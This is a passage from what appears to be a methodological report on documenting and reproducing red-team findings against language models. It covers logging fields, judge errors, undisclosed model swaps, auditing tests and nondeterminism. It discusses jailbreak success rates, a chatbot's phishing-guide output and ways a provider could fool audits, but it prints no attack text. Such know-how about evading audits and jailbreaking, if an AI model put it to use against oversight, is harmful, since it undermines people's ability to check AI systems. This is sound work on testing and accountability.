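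The rule on missing information works less well in practice. Batzner and colleagues want contributors to mark an unknown setting as absent, so that nobody mistakes a default value for the real one. In the database, 81 per cent of runs have no entry for the platform that served the model, and another 18 per cent have it listed as "unknown". A blank might mean that the evaluator did not know, whoever copied the score did not look, or the model ran on the evaluator's own computer, a case that has a separate field. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a digest of comments on the schema from July 2026, shows that contributors had not settled whether "unknown" suits every kind of field.

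A red-team record should distinguish at least "none", "not applicable", "unknown" and "withheld". "Withheld" lets an auditor know that somebody has the answer.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* attributes the missing platform names to model providers. However, 71 per cent of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, so the gaps may have more to do with what researchers put in their papers or what the import program could extract.

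Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and used the format to compare their scores with the official ones. On one benchmark, the rerun and the official results each had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but none of the items were the same. A software library had changed the order of the rows in a table, so the program had picked different items and given them the same numbers. Matching the items by content instead of by number exposed the error. A red teamer should likewise save the text of request 37, because the number may refer to a different request three months later.

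On another benchmark, the official record gave one model a score of zero because all its answers were empty. The model had produced text, but every answer began with a line break, which the settings treated as the signal to stop. The official run used an outside provider, Together.ai. The rerun used local software and produced answers that were not empty, some of which earned points. A red-team judge would probably count an empty answer as a failed attack, so the same fault would make a system look safer than it is. The empty answers were visible in the shared format, but Batzner and colleagues needed HELM's more detailed files to explain them. Red teamers should therefore keep their original logs even if they publish in a common format.

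### What the schema lacks for red teaming

Batzner and colleagues included a field in their schema only if an existing framework or publication reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and other people would probably be able to supply it. These criteria keep the schema practical but favour ordinary benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions. The schema has no dedicated fields for the threat model, the number of scripts tried, the severity of an answer or the status of a fix. A red teamer could put these under "additional details", which accepts anything, but two organisations would probably choose different names for them.

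Some existing fields also fit red teaming badly. Each record describes one model, but an automated attack may involve an attacker, a target and a judge. The converter for data from Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), preserves the judge's model and instructions if the log contains them, but the record has no obvious place for the attacker. The contributors plan to support several models in one record.

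The entry for each test item includes whether the answer was "correct", which after an attack could mean either that the model refused or that the attacker succeeded. Each item is also identified by a hash of its exact input. An attack script that adapts to its target writes different text each time, so the same goal would get a new hash on every run unless goals had their own identifiers.

The AI Flaw Report, from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), is stronger on severity and follow-up. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, presents it as a form for outsiders who have found a flaw and want it fixed. The form asks for the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates and tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. To save effort, the submission system fills in some fields automatically,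 and others are optional.

Longpre and Appel also recommend that reports about a model's output include statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Reporting a rate, rather than only showing that the output can occur, requires extra fields in the record. This works better as a recommendation than a requirement, because an outsider who has found one usable attack plan should report it before spending weeks measuring how often it appears.

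A flaw in one system often exists in similar systems, so Longpre and Appel propose a central body that would pass each report on to every company affected. A record can help by listing the other systems on which the tester tried the same input, including those where the input failed. Anthropic's dispute with the US government over Fable 5 depended partly on what other public models could do.

Longpre and Appel distinguish three degrees of independence: a developer's own staff, researchers under contract to the developer, and researchers with no contract. The options Batzner and colleagues describe for an evaluator are the developer, an independent party and the person who contributed the record. Contracted red teamers do not clearly fit any of these, which matters because a contract may affect what testers can see and publish. In July, Every Eval Ever's contributors were still debating how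 to define some fields, including the evaluator field.

### What testing tools save by default

Testers do not have to type most of these fields by hand, because Inspect writes a log every time it runs a test. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for the model and its settings, the installed software versions, the judge, the number of repetitions and the revision of the test code. A flag shows whether the code contained changes outside that revision, in which case the revision number does not identify what ran. If somebody changes a setting during the test, the log records the change, who made it and when. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log also keeps an edited score's original value and the editor's reason, and a single command turns a log into a settings file for a rerun.

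Inspect saves the conversation for each test item, but by default it saves the raw requests only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. UK AISI reasons that a few calls are enough to check that the right text is being sent, and that keeping every call takes up storage. Checking those first calls would have exposed Kozłowski's fault, but it could miss a fault that appears partway through a run, as happened with CASCADE's blocking threshold. Red teamers seldom run short of storage, so it makes sense for them to turn on full logging.

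According to Microsoft, PyRIT keeps both the tester's original prompt and the text after any conversion, such as into Base64. A reader needs the original to understand the request and the converted text to repeat the attack. PyRIT also labels each attack a success, a failure or undetermined, and has a field for the judge's reasons.

PyRIT also computes a hash of each component's configuration, and a separate "eval hash" that ignores details such as the web address of the service. The same set-up then gets the same eval hash wherever it runs, so testers can easily group its results. But the eval hash is close to the fixed fingerprint that Batzner and colleagues decided against. In their HELM rerun, one model gave empty answers through an outside provider but not on local software, so testers who group results by eval hash should still check whether the results differ between services.

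garak writes a full report, a summary page and a "hit log" that contains only the successful attacks. The full report includes an entry for the set-up, which in an example from NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results* gives garak's version, the chosen attacks and the target's name. The hit log is enough for existence proofs but not for a rate.

DefectDojo, a program for tracking security flaws, imports garak's hit log and not the full report. According to DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, the program merges hits with the same attack type, target and detector into one finding, and derives the severity from the detector's score, adjusted for the type of attack. A high score may mean only that the response clearly matched a pattern, so it is a poor guide to how much harm the response could do. A person should review these ratings, at least for the worst findings. For PyRIT results,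 the import described in DefectDojo's *PyRIT* keeps the conversation's identifier, so an engineer can find the transcript.

Even basic terms differ between tools. garak's *attempt* defines an attempt as one prompt with all the responses to it, so five tries at the same prompt count as one attempt. garak's reports can give both the share of all responses that were harmful and the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response within a set number of tries. If a jailbreak works exactly once in five tries on every prompt, the first figure is 20 per cent and the second, measured over those five tries, is 100 per cent. The record should therefore define its rate in words as well as giving the number.

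### Conversations, agents and human testers

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker works towards the goal over several messages. The whole conversation counts as one attempt, so the record has to include every message in order and the maximum number of turns. Some attackers go back to an earlier point and try a different path. If the record reports a success rate, it has to include the abandoned paths too, because they were part of the effort.

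GOAT, one of garak's multi-turn attacks, uses two judges. According to garak, an internal judge stops the conversation when it detects a success, and a separate detector then decides the final result. If the internal judge mistakes failures for successes, it will stop conversations that might have succeeded a few turns later, and the measured success rate will be too low. The record therefore needs the versions of both judges. The internal judge's reasons, which are optional in garak, would help an auditor spot this problem.

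AI agents can do harm without writing anything harmful, for example by deleting a file or sending private data to a stranger. In such cases the evidence is a tool call and its effect, so the record has to list the available tools, the agent's permissions, the files and accounts it started with, every tool call and result, and the state of the environment at the end. If the agent read web pages during the attack, the tester should save copies, since the pages may change before anyone reruns the test.

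Inspect has fields for much of this, including the rules for approving tool calls and any limit that halted the agent. It also records when a request fell back from one model to another. A tester who overlooked the fallback could attribute a dangerous action to a model that did not take it.

Human testers leave less of a record than scripts do. Someone who chats with a product in a browser usually cannot see the system prompt or the temperature, and may not think of a casual opening question as part of an attack. If the whole session is recorded automatically, nobody has to decide later which messages were relevant. The record should include the testers' instructions, just as it would an attacker model's. It should also include their expertise, the hours they spent and the type of account they used, since these can affect the result. Testers can often be identified by a role and a code number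 instead of a name.

### How complete does a record have to be?

There is a good case for rejecting records with gaps. Testers often cannot fill the gaps later, and they have little reason to avoid them if they know that blanks are acceptable. Every Eval Ever accepts partial records, and on average across the 31 formats, only 23 per cent of its entries give the temperature. Much of the missing information might take little effort to provide. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş drew up a ten-item reporting checklist, which they think the builders of similar defences could complete from data they already have.

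But a rule that required every field would exclude many useful findings. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict format would exclude existing results, which can be expensive to produce again. By their rough estimate, repeating the runs in the database would cost about 370,000 dollars with an expensive model and a judge, but only about 4,000 with a very cheap model and no judge. Red teaming has a stronger reason to allow gaps, because outsiders usually cannot find out which filters a company uses. If that field were mandatory, the company could make every outside finding incomplete by keeping its filters secret.

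The minimum record should probably depend on who has the information and what the record has to prove. Testers can save their own inputs, the responses, the dates and the number of attempts, so there is little excuse for leaving these out. They can mark details that only the developer has as "unknown" or "withheld". A record with such gaps can still prove that a failure occurred. It can also support a failure rate for the day of the test, but nobody should use that rate as evidence that a later improvement came from the model. Testers who have lost the records of their failed attempts cannot report a rate, although each success may still be worth reporting.

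### The example as a record

The March test of the chatbot produced a rate and an existence proof, and each needs its own record. The table shows both records as they stand in September, after judge J1's fault was discovered, with invented details where the example had none. As in Every Eval Ever, the tester marks the rate as disputed but keeps the figure of 20 per cent, and will add a new record after rescoring the responses. The existence proof, a phishing guide, is not in dispute. The chatbot refused the same request in June, but one refusal does not show that anyone has fixed the flaw.

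| Field | Record 1: attack success rate | Record 2: phishing guide |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The attack achieved 20 of 100 goals | The chatbot wrote a usable guide to building a phishing website |
| Model | Version 1, exact snapshot name saved | Same |
| System prompt | A, full text saved | Same |
| Filters | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tools | None | None |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7; others unknown | Same |
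| Threat model | A customer who can send text but cannot change the system prompt | Same |
| Attack script | Release 1.2, code saved | Same |
| Attempts and stopping rule | One attempt per goal, no retries | One attempt |
| Selection | All 100 requests, from a list fixed before the test; no other scripts tried | The expert read the 20 responses that J1 had marked as successes |
| Inputs and outputs | All 100 inputs and responses, with a hash of the file | Input 37 and response 37 in full |
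| Judge | J1, model and instructions saved | Outside expert, written reasons saved |
| Threshold | Score of 0.5 or more; "unsure" counts as a failure | The steps would work as written |
| Judge's measured error | Not measured | Not measured |
| People | Independent tester, no contract with the developer | Same tester; expert in online fraud |
| Dates | Attack on 10 March, scoring on 11 March | Attack on 10 March, review on 18 March |
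| Policy violated | Listed separately for each request | Developer's ban on helping with fraud |
| Severity | Not rated, because the types of harm vary | High, according to the expert: a beginner could follow the guide |
| Status | Disputed since September because of J1's errors | Confirmed; reported to the developer on 20 March; fix unknown |
| Links | June retest: ASR of 8 per cent with version 2, system prompt B and judge J2 | Derived from response 37 in record 1; June retest: one attempt, refused |

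## How can a record show which model was tested?

The record of the March test identifies the model as version 1 and gives its exact snapshot name. But the provider decides what answers requests sent to that name, and can change it later. How much more a tester can record depends mainly on whether the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers.

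### Hashing the weights

Anyone who runs a published model on their own computer can identify its weights exactly, usually with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a small program that compares a model file's size and hash with the expected values and does not start the model if either differs.

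A matching hash shows that the file has the expected contents but, as Fisa notes, little else. A tester who copied both the file and its hash from an impostor's website would still get a match. Someone could also replace the file after the check but before the model loads. A hash also doesn't prove that the model ran. Caleta can write a log of each run, but the log is unsigned and comes from the program whose behaviour it describes.

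Even an honestly reported hash doesn't capture several things that affect a model's answers. One is quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A quantised file has its own hash, so the hash of the developer's original file would identify the wrong one. Some software quantises the weights while loading them, so the hash matches the file but not the model that runs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that quantisation cut the score of Llama 3 8B on a maths benchmark from about 20 to 15 per cent, but left the much larger 70B version at about 36. They measured accuracy, not refusals, so these figures don't show how quantisation affects an attack success rate (ASR).

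The chat template is a pattern of markers that shows the model where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. It is often stored in a separate file from the weights, so two testers with identical weights may send the model different text.

The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can also affect the output. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to two small models on their own machines and to commercial services that offered the same models. They set every system to always pick the most likely next word, which should remove randomness. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed.

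A good record for an open model includes the hash of the file the tester loaded, the template, the engine's exact build and the settings used to start it. Fisa's test with a real model pins the quantised file and the build of its engine, llama.cpp.

### Names, routes and hidden parts

Red teamers reach most commercial models through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests over the internet. They never see the model's files, so they have to rely on its name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives gpt-4o as an example of an alias and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 as an example of a snapshot, a dated version of a model. An alias can refer to different models over time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that the name deepseek-chat has been available continuously since May 2024, while DeepSeek has replaced the model behind it several times.

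Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on what they disclose about such changes. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document names that customers can use to stay on one snapshot. Two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. None publishes enough for an outsider to connect an API response to the safety evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. The tester in the example therefore can't confirm that the developer's published safety results for version 1 apply to the system that answered in March. One author assigned the scores and a co-author checked them. They relied on public documents, so developers may well keep such links internally.

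Even a snapshot name fixes only the model. The provider can still change the system prompt, filters, tools or routing, which is the choice of model or server that handles each request. Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" for an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists some incidents. Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt three times in 2025, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. In the same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Two testers who sent the same attack to the same snapshot in the same minute could have reached different servers, only one of which was faulty.

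None of the nine developers reveals in its API responses which model a request was routed to. If a product sends simple requests to a cheap model and harder ones to a strong model, a short attack and a long one may reach different models under the same name. Some APIs return a backend fingerprint, a code for the configuration that handled the request. Saving it with every response is worthwhile because a new code is a clear warning that something has changed. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since the provider decides which changes alter it.

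The tester also needs to record who supplied access to the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. These services appeared in 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (each is one model at one service) from three of the resellers. They compared each endpoint's answers with the characteristic answers of known models, and 11 endpoints did not match the model advertised. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

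Some harmfulness scores were well below those of the official service, while others were nearly twice as high. A red teamer who used such a service could publish an alarming attack success rate for a model that never received the attacks. Zhang and colleagues stress that matching answers in this way supports a conclusion about which model replied but doesn't prove it. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by sending requests directly to the developer and saving the web address that received them.

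### How often do hosted models change?

The best-known study of drift, from 2023, compared versions of ChatGPT released a few months apart. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these were openly different versions. The study is evidence that an update can change a model's behaviour, but it couldn't show whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

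Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers for changes every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them, partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but their rate of suspected changes was also higher. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years of observation, while the other seven providers had 34 in about 31. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none.

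These figures are rough. Nobody outside the providers knows what happened. Only two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied to questions, and neither would give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 looks trivial, because the text of the possible next words changed but their probabilities did not. However, Chauvin and colleagues probably missed smaller changes, because they counted only large jumps. They could monitor only services that reveal the model's probabilities, which left out Anthropic.

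Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later used a method that needs only text. They checked 53 endpoints, mostly cheap ones, once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. A red teamer who relied on the model's name and didn't read the changelog would have attributed the new model's failures to the old one.

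Measurements of refusals are the most relevant to red teaming. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more of the passages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication. OpenAI had announced neither change, and Dai and colleagues could only guess at the reasons.

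This is compatible with the finding of no changes at OpenAI's endpoints during an overlapping period, because the hourly check sent the model only the letter "x", which would not set off a filter for a particular subject. A model can pass that check while the system around it becomes stricter in ways an attacker would notice.

### Testing whether it is still the same model

A tester who suspects a change can compare two sets of answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference copy of the model (A) and from the API under suspicion (B). Each answer has up to 50 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy,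 is then:

```
distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B)
           − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)
```

Suppose two answers from A agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from B also agree at 12, and an answer from A agrees with one from B at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If A and B were the same model, the distance would be close to zero, apart from chance. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, calculates the distance again and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the result counts as a difference.

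The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that were quantised or had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but caught swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three times in four. It had much less power to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. So a hash of the published file doesn't identify what a hosting company serves, even for an open model.

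A test based on probabilities is cheaper and more sensitive. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the prompt "x", request a single token in reply and save these logarithms. They do this repeatedly before and after a suspected change, average the values for each token in each period, and use the mean absolute difference between the averages as the test statistic. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 146 dollars for model equality testing. But only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

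The text-only method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the likeliest next one. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it alternates between the two. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found border inputs on about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched.

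A dishonest provider can defeat most of these tests. When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of a model's answers with answers from a quantised version, model equality testing flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider's answers. A provider could also recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the real model, or stop returning probabilities. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because a system prompt can make it claim to be a different model.

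Honest providers choose their own temperatures, system prompts and other settings, so a strict test would often wrongly flag them for swapping the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calibrated tests to allow for this variation. Model equality testing then had no power to detect a provider that used another model for 10 per cent of 200 requests.

*API-TAIL* proposes a test that uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each response is, given the prompt. The test then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most of the variation expected from an honest endpoint, and counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. Its power to detect a substituted model was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 settings, and it raised false alarms at most 7 per cent of the time on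 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. But when the substitute was an older release of the same model, served by the developer's own platform, the power in one setting was zero even with 400 requests. This matters to red teamers because two releases of a model may differ mainly in their safety training. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT.

An audit can raise an alarm when only the model's settings have changed. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a swapped model 78 per cent of the time and a slight change in temperature only 8 per cent of the time. But it flagged an unchanged model 61 per cent of the time after a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort.

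### Filling in the model field

For a closed model, the only reference an outsider can get is an earlier sample from the same API. The tester has to collect it at the time of the attack, even if nothing seems wrong. In the example, 25 ordinary prompts with ten answers each would be enough for model equality testing. A few requests that the chatbot refused are also worth adding, because ordinary prompts may never trigger a filter. The tester can repeat the whole set halfway through a long test, or a month later, to check whether version 1 is still the same.

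*ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long sessions with coding assistants, simply lists each model's exact API name and the dates of data collection. One of the names is claude-sonnet-4-6, with data from 11 to 22 April. Abraham and Bucknall give that name as an example of an alias. If they are right, a later reader needs the dates to work out which snapshot produced the answers. The study also used claude-sonnet-4-6 to judge answers collected in July and September, so the judge could have changed between the two batches if the alias was pointed to a different snapshot.

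The entry "version 1, exact snapshot name saved" could therefore grow into something like this:

| Entry | March test | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Name requested | Full snapshot name, not an alias | Which release the tester asked for |
| Name returned | Saved with each of the 100 responses | Whether the provider reported a different model |
| Route | Developer's own API, web address saved | That no reseller was involved |
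| Backend fingerprint | Saved with each response, one code throughout | That the provider registered no change during the run |
| Time | Saved for every call | Which outages and changelog entries are relevant |
| Changelog | Copy saved on the day | What the developer had disclosed by then |
| Probe answers | 25 ordinary prompts with ten answers each, and five refused requests | Whether the same name later gives the same behaviour |
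| Judge J1 | The same entries for the judge's model | Whether the judge changed between scorings |

None of this proves which weights produced the answers. Cai and colleagues think that secure hardware could, but providers would have to adopt it.

### When the model is gone

Providers eventually stop serving a model, sometimes quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used a commercial hosting service to rank eight open models by how consistently they identified the parts of a prompt. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. The service withdrew some of the fifteen models named in the study on 16 June and more on 15 July. When Sarkar checked on 17 August, ten were gone, including four of the eight ranked models.

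Sarkar saved 293 raw outputs, so anyone can still repeat much of the analysis. Without them, Sarkar writes, half the paper would be "unfalsifiable". However, a DeepSeek model returned no usable answer in 27 logged attempts, and an early version of the study called it inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the testing program had timed out after 60 seconds, too soon for a model that reasons at length before it answers. Nobody could check because the model had been withdrawn. A red teamer could similarly mistake a timeout for a refusal.

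Saving a model's outputs is the easiest way to preserve evidence in case the model is retired, and the only way that the tester controls completely. After retirement, an auditor can still rescore the saved outputs, but can't try a variation on the attack or test whether it would have worked with more attempts.

Running new attempts on the same model requires its weights. For an open model, the tester can keep a copy of the weights file and check its hash before using it again. Sarkar's ten models were open, so copies may well survive elsewhere, but Sarkar can't prove that the hosting service was running those exact weights. For a closed model, the developer could place the weights in escrow, where a neutral party holds a copy and releases it only on agreed terms. Developers would probably resist, because the second copy could also be stolen. The deposit would also have to include the system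 prompt, filters and inference engine, because an auditor with only the weights couldn't test the full system that produced the finding.

The remaining option is for the developer to restore the old system and either run the auditor's inputs or give the auditor access. This is possible only if the developer has kept the system. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That commitment keeps a rerun possible, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to query retired models, and it doesn't cover old filters and system prompts.

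An auditor who does get access should first check that the developer has restored the right system. The auditor can send the March probe prompts again and use model equality testing to compare the new answers with the recorded ones. If the test finds a mismatch, the auditor would have reason to ask questions before running any attacks. A match would be weaker evidence if the developer had already seen the probes, so the tester has some reason to keep part of the set private.

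Most of this work is best done before the shutdown. If the provider announces a retirement date, the tester can use the remaining weeks to repeat the most serious findings, collect more attempts for rates based on small samples, and save a last set of probe answers. In Sarkar's case, the first models disappeared five days after the measurements ended, so it would be unwise to delay any of it.

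## What counts as reproducing a finding?

Suppose someone doubts the March test, in which 20 of 100 attacks on version 1 of a chatbot succeeded. They could check the arithmetic, rescore the saved responses, resend the same requests, or ask a new team to devise its own attacks. People call all four "reproducing" a finding, but each requires different records and supports a different conclusion.

| Check | What the checker does | What the record has to contain | What a match establishes |
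|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Calculates the rate again from the saved verdicts | Every verdict, including failures, and the counting rule | The published number follows from the verdicts |
| Rescore | Applies a judge again to the saved responses | Every request and response in full, and the judge's version and instructions | The responses support the verdicts |
| Rerun | Sends the saved inputs to the same system | The exact inputs, settings, snapshot name and number of attempts | These inputs still make the system fail |
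| Attack afresh | Has a new team pursue the same weakness with its own inputs | The goal, the threat model, the test for success and the effort spent | The weakness does not depend on the original wording, code or tester |

With each row down the table, a match becomes stronger evidence and a mismatch becomes weaker evidence. If a report claims 20 successes but the saved verdicts contain 18, somebody has made a mistake. If a new team can't break the chatbot, the weakness may be gone, or the team may have been less skilled or stopped too soon.

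### Recomputing and rescoring

Recomputing needs no model and often takes only minutes. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks. The attack success rates (ASRs) differed from the published ones by +0.26 percentage points on average, with a mean absolute gap of 5.7 points and a range from −16 to +20. Readers can check these gaps only because the paper prints both rates for every attack. Three of the printed gaps don't match the rates beside them. One attack went from 97.0 to 87.5 per cent, a gap of −9.5, but the table gives −6.3. The errors are harmless, since recalculating from the rates leaves the mean at +0.26 and raises the mean absolute gap only to 5.9.

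The mean gap is small because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Gaps of +20 and −16 average +2, and six of the 30 attacks missed the published rate by more than 10 points. The mean shows whether the rebuilt attacks were too strong or too weak overall, but not how close any one of them came. It also depends on a retry rule that applied only to attacks that scored too low. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, Fang and colleagues had an agent try to repair it and kept the better result. On six hard cases, the repairs cut the average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without the repairs, the overall mean would probably have been below zero.

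Rescoring can reveal much larger problems. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. One attack had an ASR of 96.0 per cent when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The ASR was 62.7 per cent when a trained classifier scored the responses, and 2.7 per cent when a language model graded how specific and convincing they were. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request. Anyone who rescored the responses with the phrase rule would get 96.0 per cent again, which would confirm that the testers had applied the rule correctly but not that the attack worked.

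A comparison of judges is fair only if they score the same responses. Even here they did not quite do so, because the attack produced several responses per request. The phrase rule counted a success if any of them passed, while the classifier scored only one, which a separate program had picked. A record therefore needs to include every candidate response and note which ones each judge scored.

Outsiders can't rescore a finding if its record contains only hashes, because a judge needs the text of the response. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that logs a hash of every prompt and response but by default leaves out the text to protect sensitive data. A rerun's hash also won't match the original if the answer differs by even a comma.

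### Why the same input gives different answers

Above temperature zero, answers to the same prompt differ mainly because the system chooses tokens at random. If the service accepts a seed, a number that starts the random generator, the tester can repeat the same choices. At temperature zero the system always takes the most likely token, but answers often still differ because computers round the results of their calculations.

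Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the result back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. BF16, a number format that many models use, is no more precise than this, so a different order of additions can shift a model's probabilities slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that shift may change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards can differ. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, but in another "know" had 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65.

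The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions varies with the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason nearly all hosted models vary at temperature zero. The lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. A red teamer who recorded every available setting still might not know how busy the server was.

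Different chips also add numbers in different orders. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models at temperature zero on three types of GPU. They got different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31 and 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and test. Yuan and colleagues found that one small reasoning model's accuracy on a maths exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two models that don't reason at length varied by less than 2 points.

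Some differences that appear to come from hardware are caused by changes in the input. One model tested by Cooper and colleagues has a chat template that puts the current date into the system prompt, so a test that ran past midnight sent the model different text. This could make results appear to differ between GPUs on up to 37.6 per cent of problems. A record of the final text of each input would reveal the change.

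Whether a model refuses seems to vary less between runs than its wording does. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models five times each at temperature zero. Responses to 5 to 12 per cent of the requests switched between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, though some of those switches came from the judge. At a temperature of 1.0, the figure was 13 to 24 per cent.

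### Paying for identical answers

Engineers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the lab's method took 55 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without it. After the lab improved one component, the method took 42 seconds.

Later estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing the order in this way lengthened one step of text generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Its own method, which pads each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant, cut the step to 32.6 milliseconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when just one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed down and the server's output fell by 56 per cent. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper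 about its own system, reports only 1.8 per cent of extra delay on one fixed combination of hardware and software.

Inference engines' "deterministic" modes also don't always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes in two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. With a Llama model, three of the four passed every test. With a Gemma model, all four sometimes calculated different numbers for the same input, for example when the engine processed a prompt in pieces instead of all at once. Qin and colleagues built an engine that passed all 5,488 comparisons and has a formal proof, but it is slower than the ordinary modes, and the proof covers only a fixed model on fixed software and hardware. Cooper and colleagues did better across hardware, getting identical text on all three GPU types for every problem except one by calculating more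 precisely and always adding in the same order. Their method is between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as the one Yuan and colleagues proposed.

*LLM-42* suggests the overhead may be why companies use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. Most people who attack a hosted model will have to treat each answer as one random draw.

Where it is available, exact replay can prove that the recorded input and settings produce the recorded response, which is useful in a dispute. But it cannot show how often the attack works with other seeds, because 100 replays with the same seed amount to one attempt.

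### How many attempts a rerun needs

Suppose a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that K attempts all fail is (1 − p)^K, so:

```
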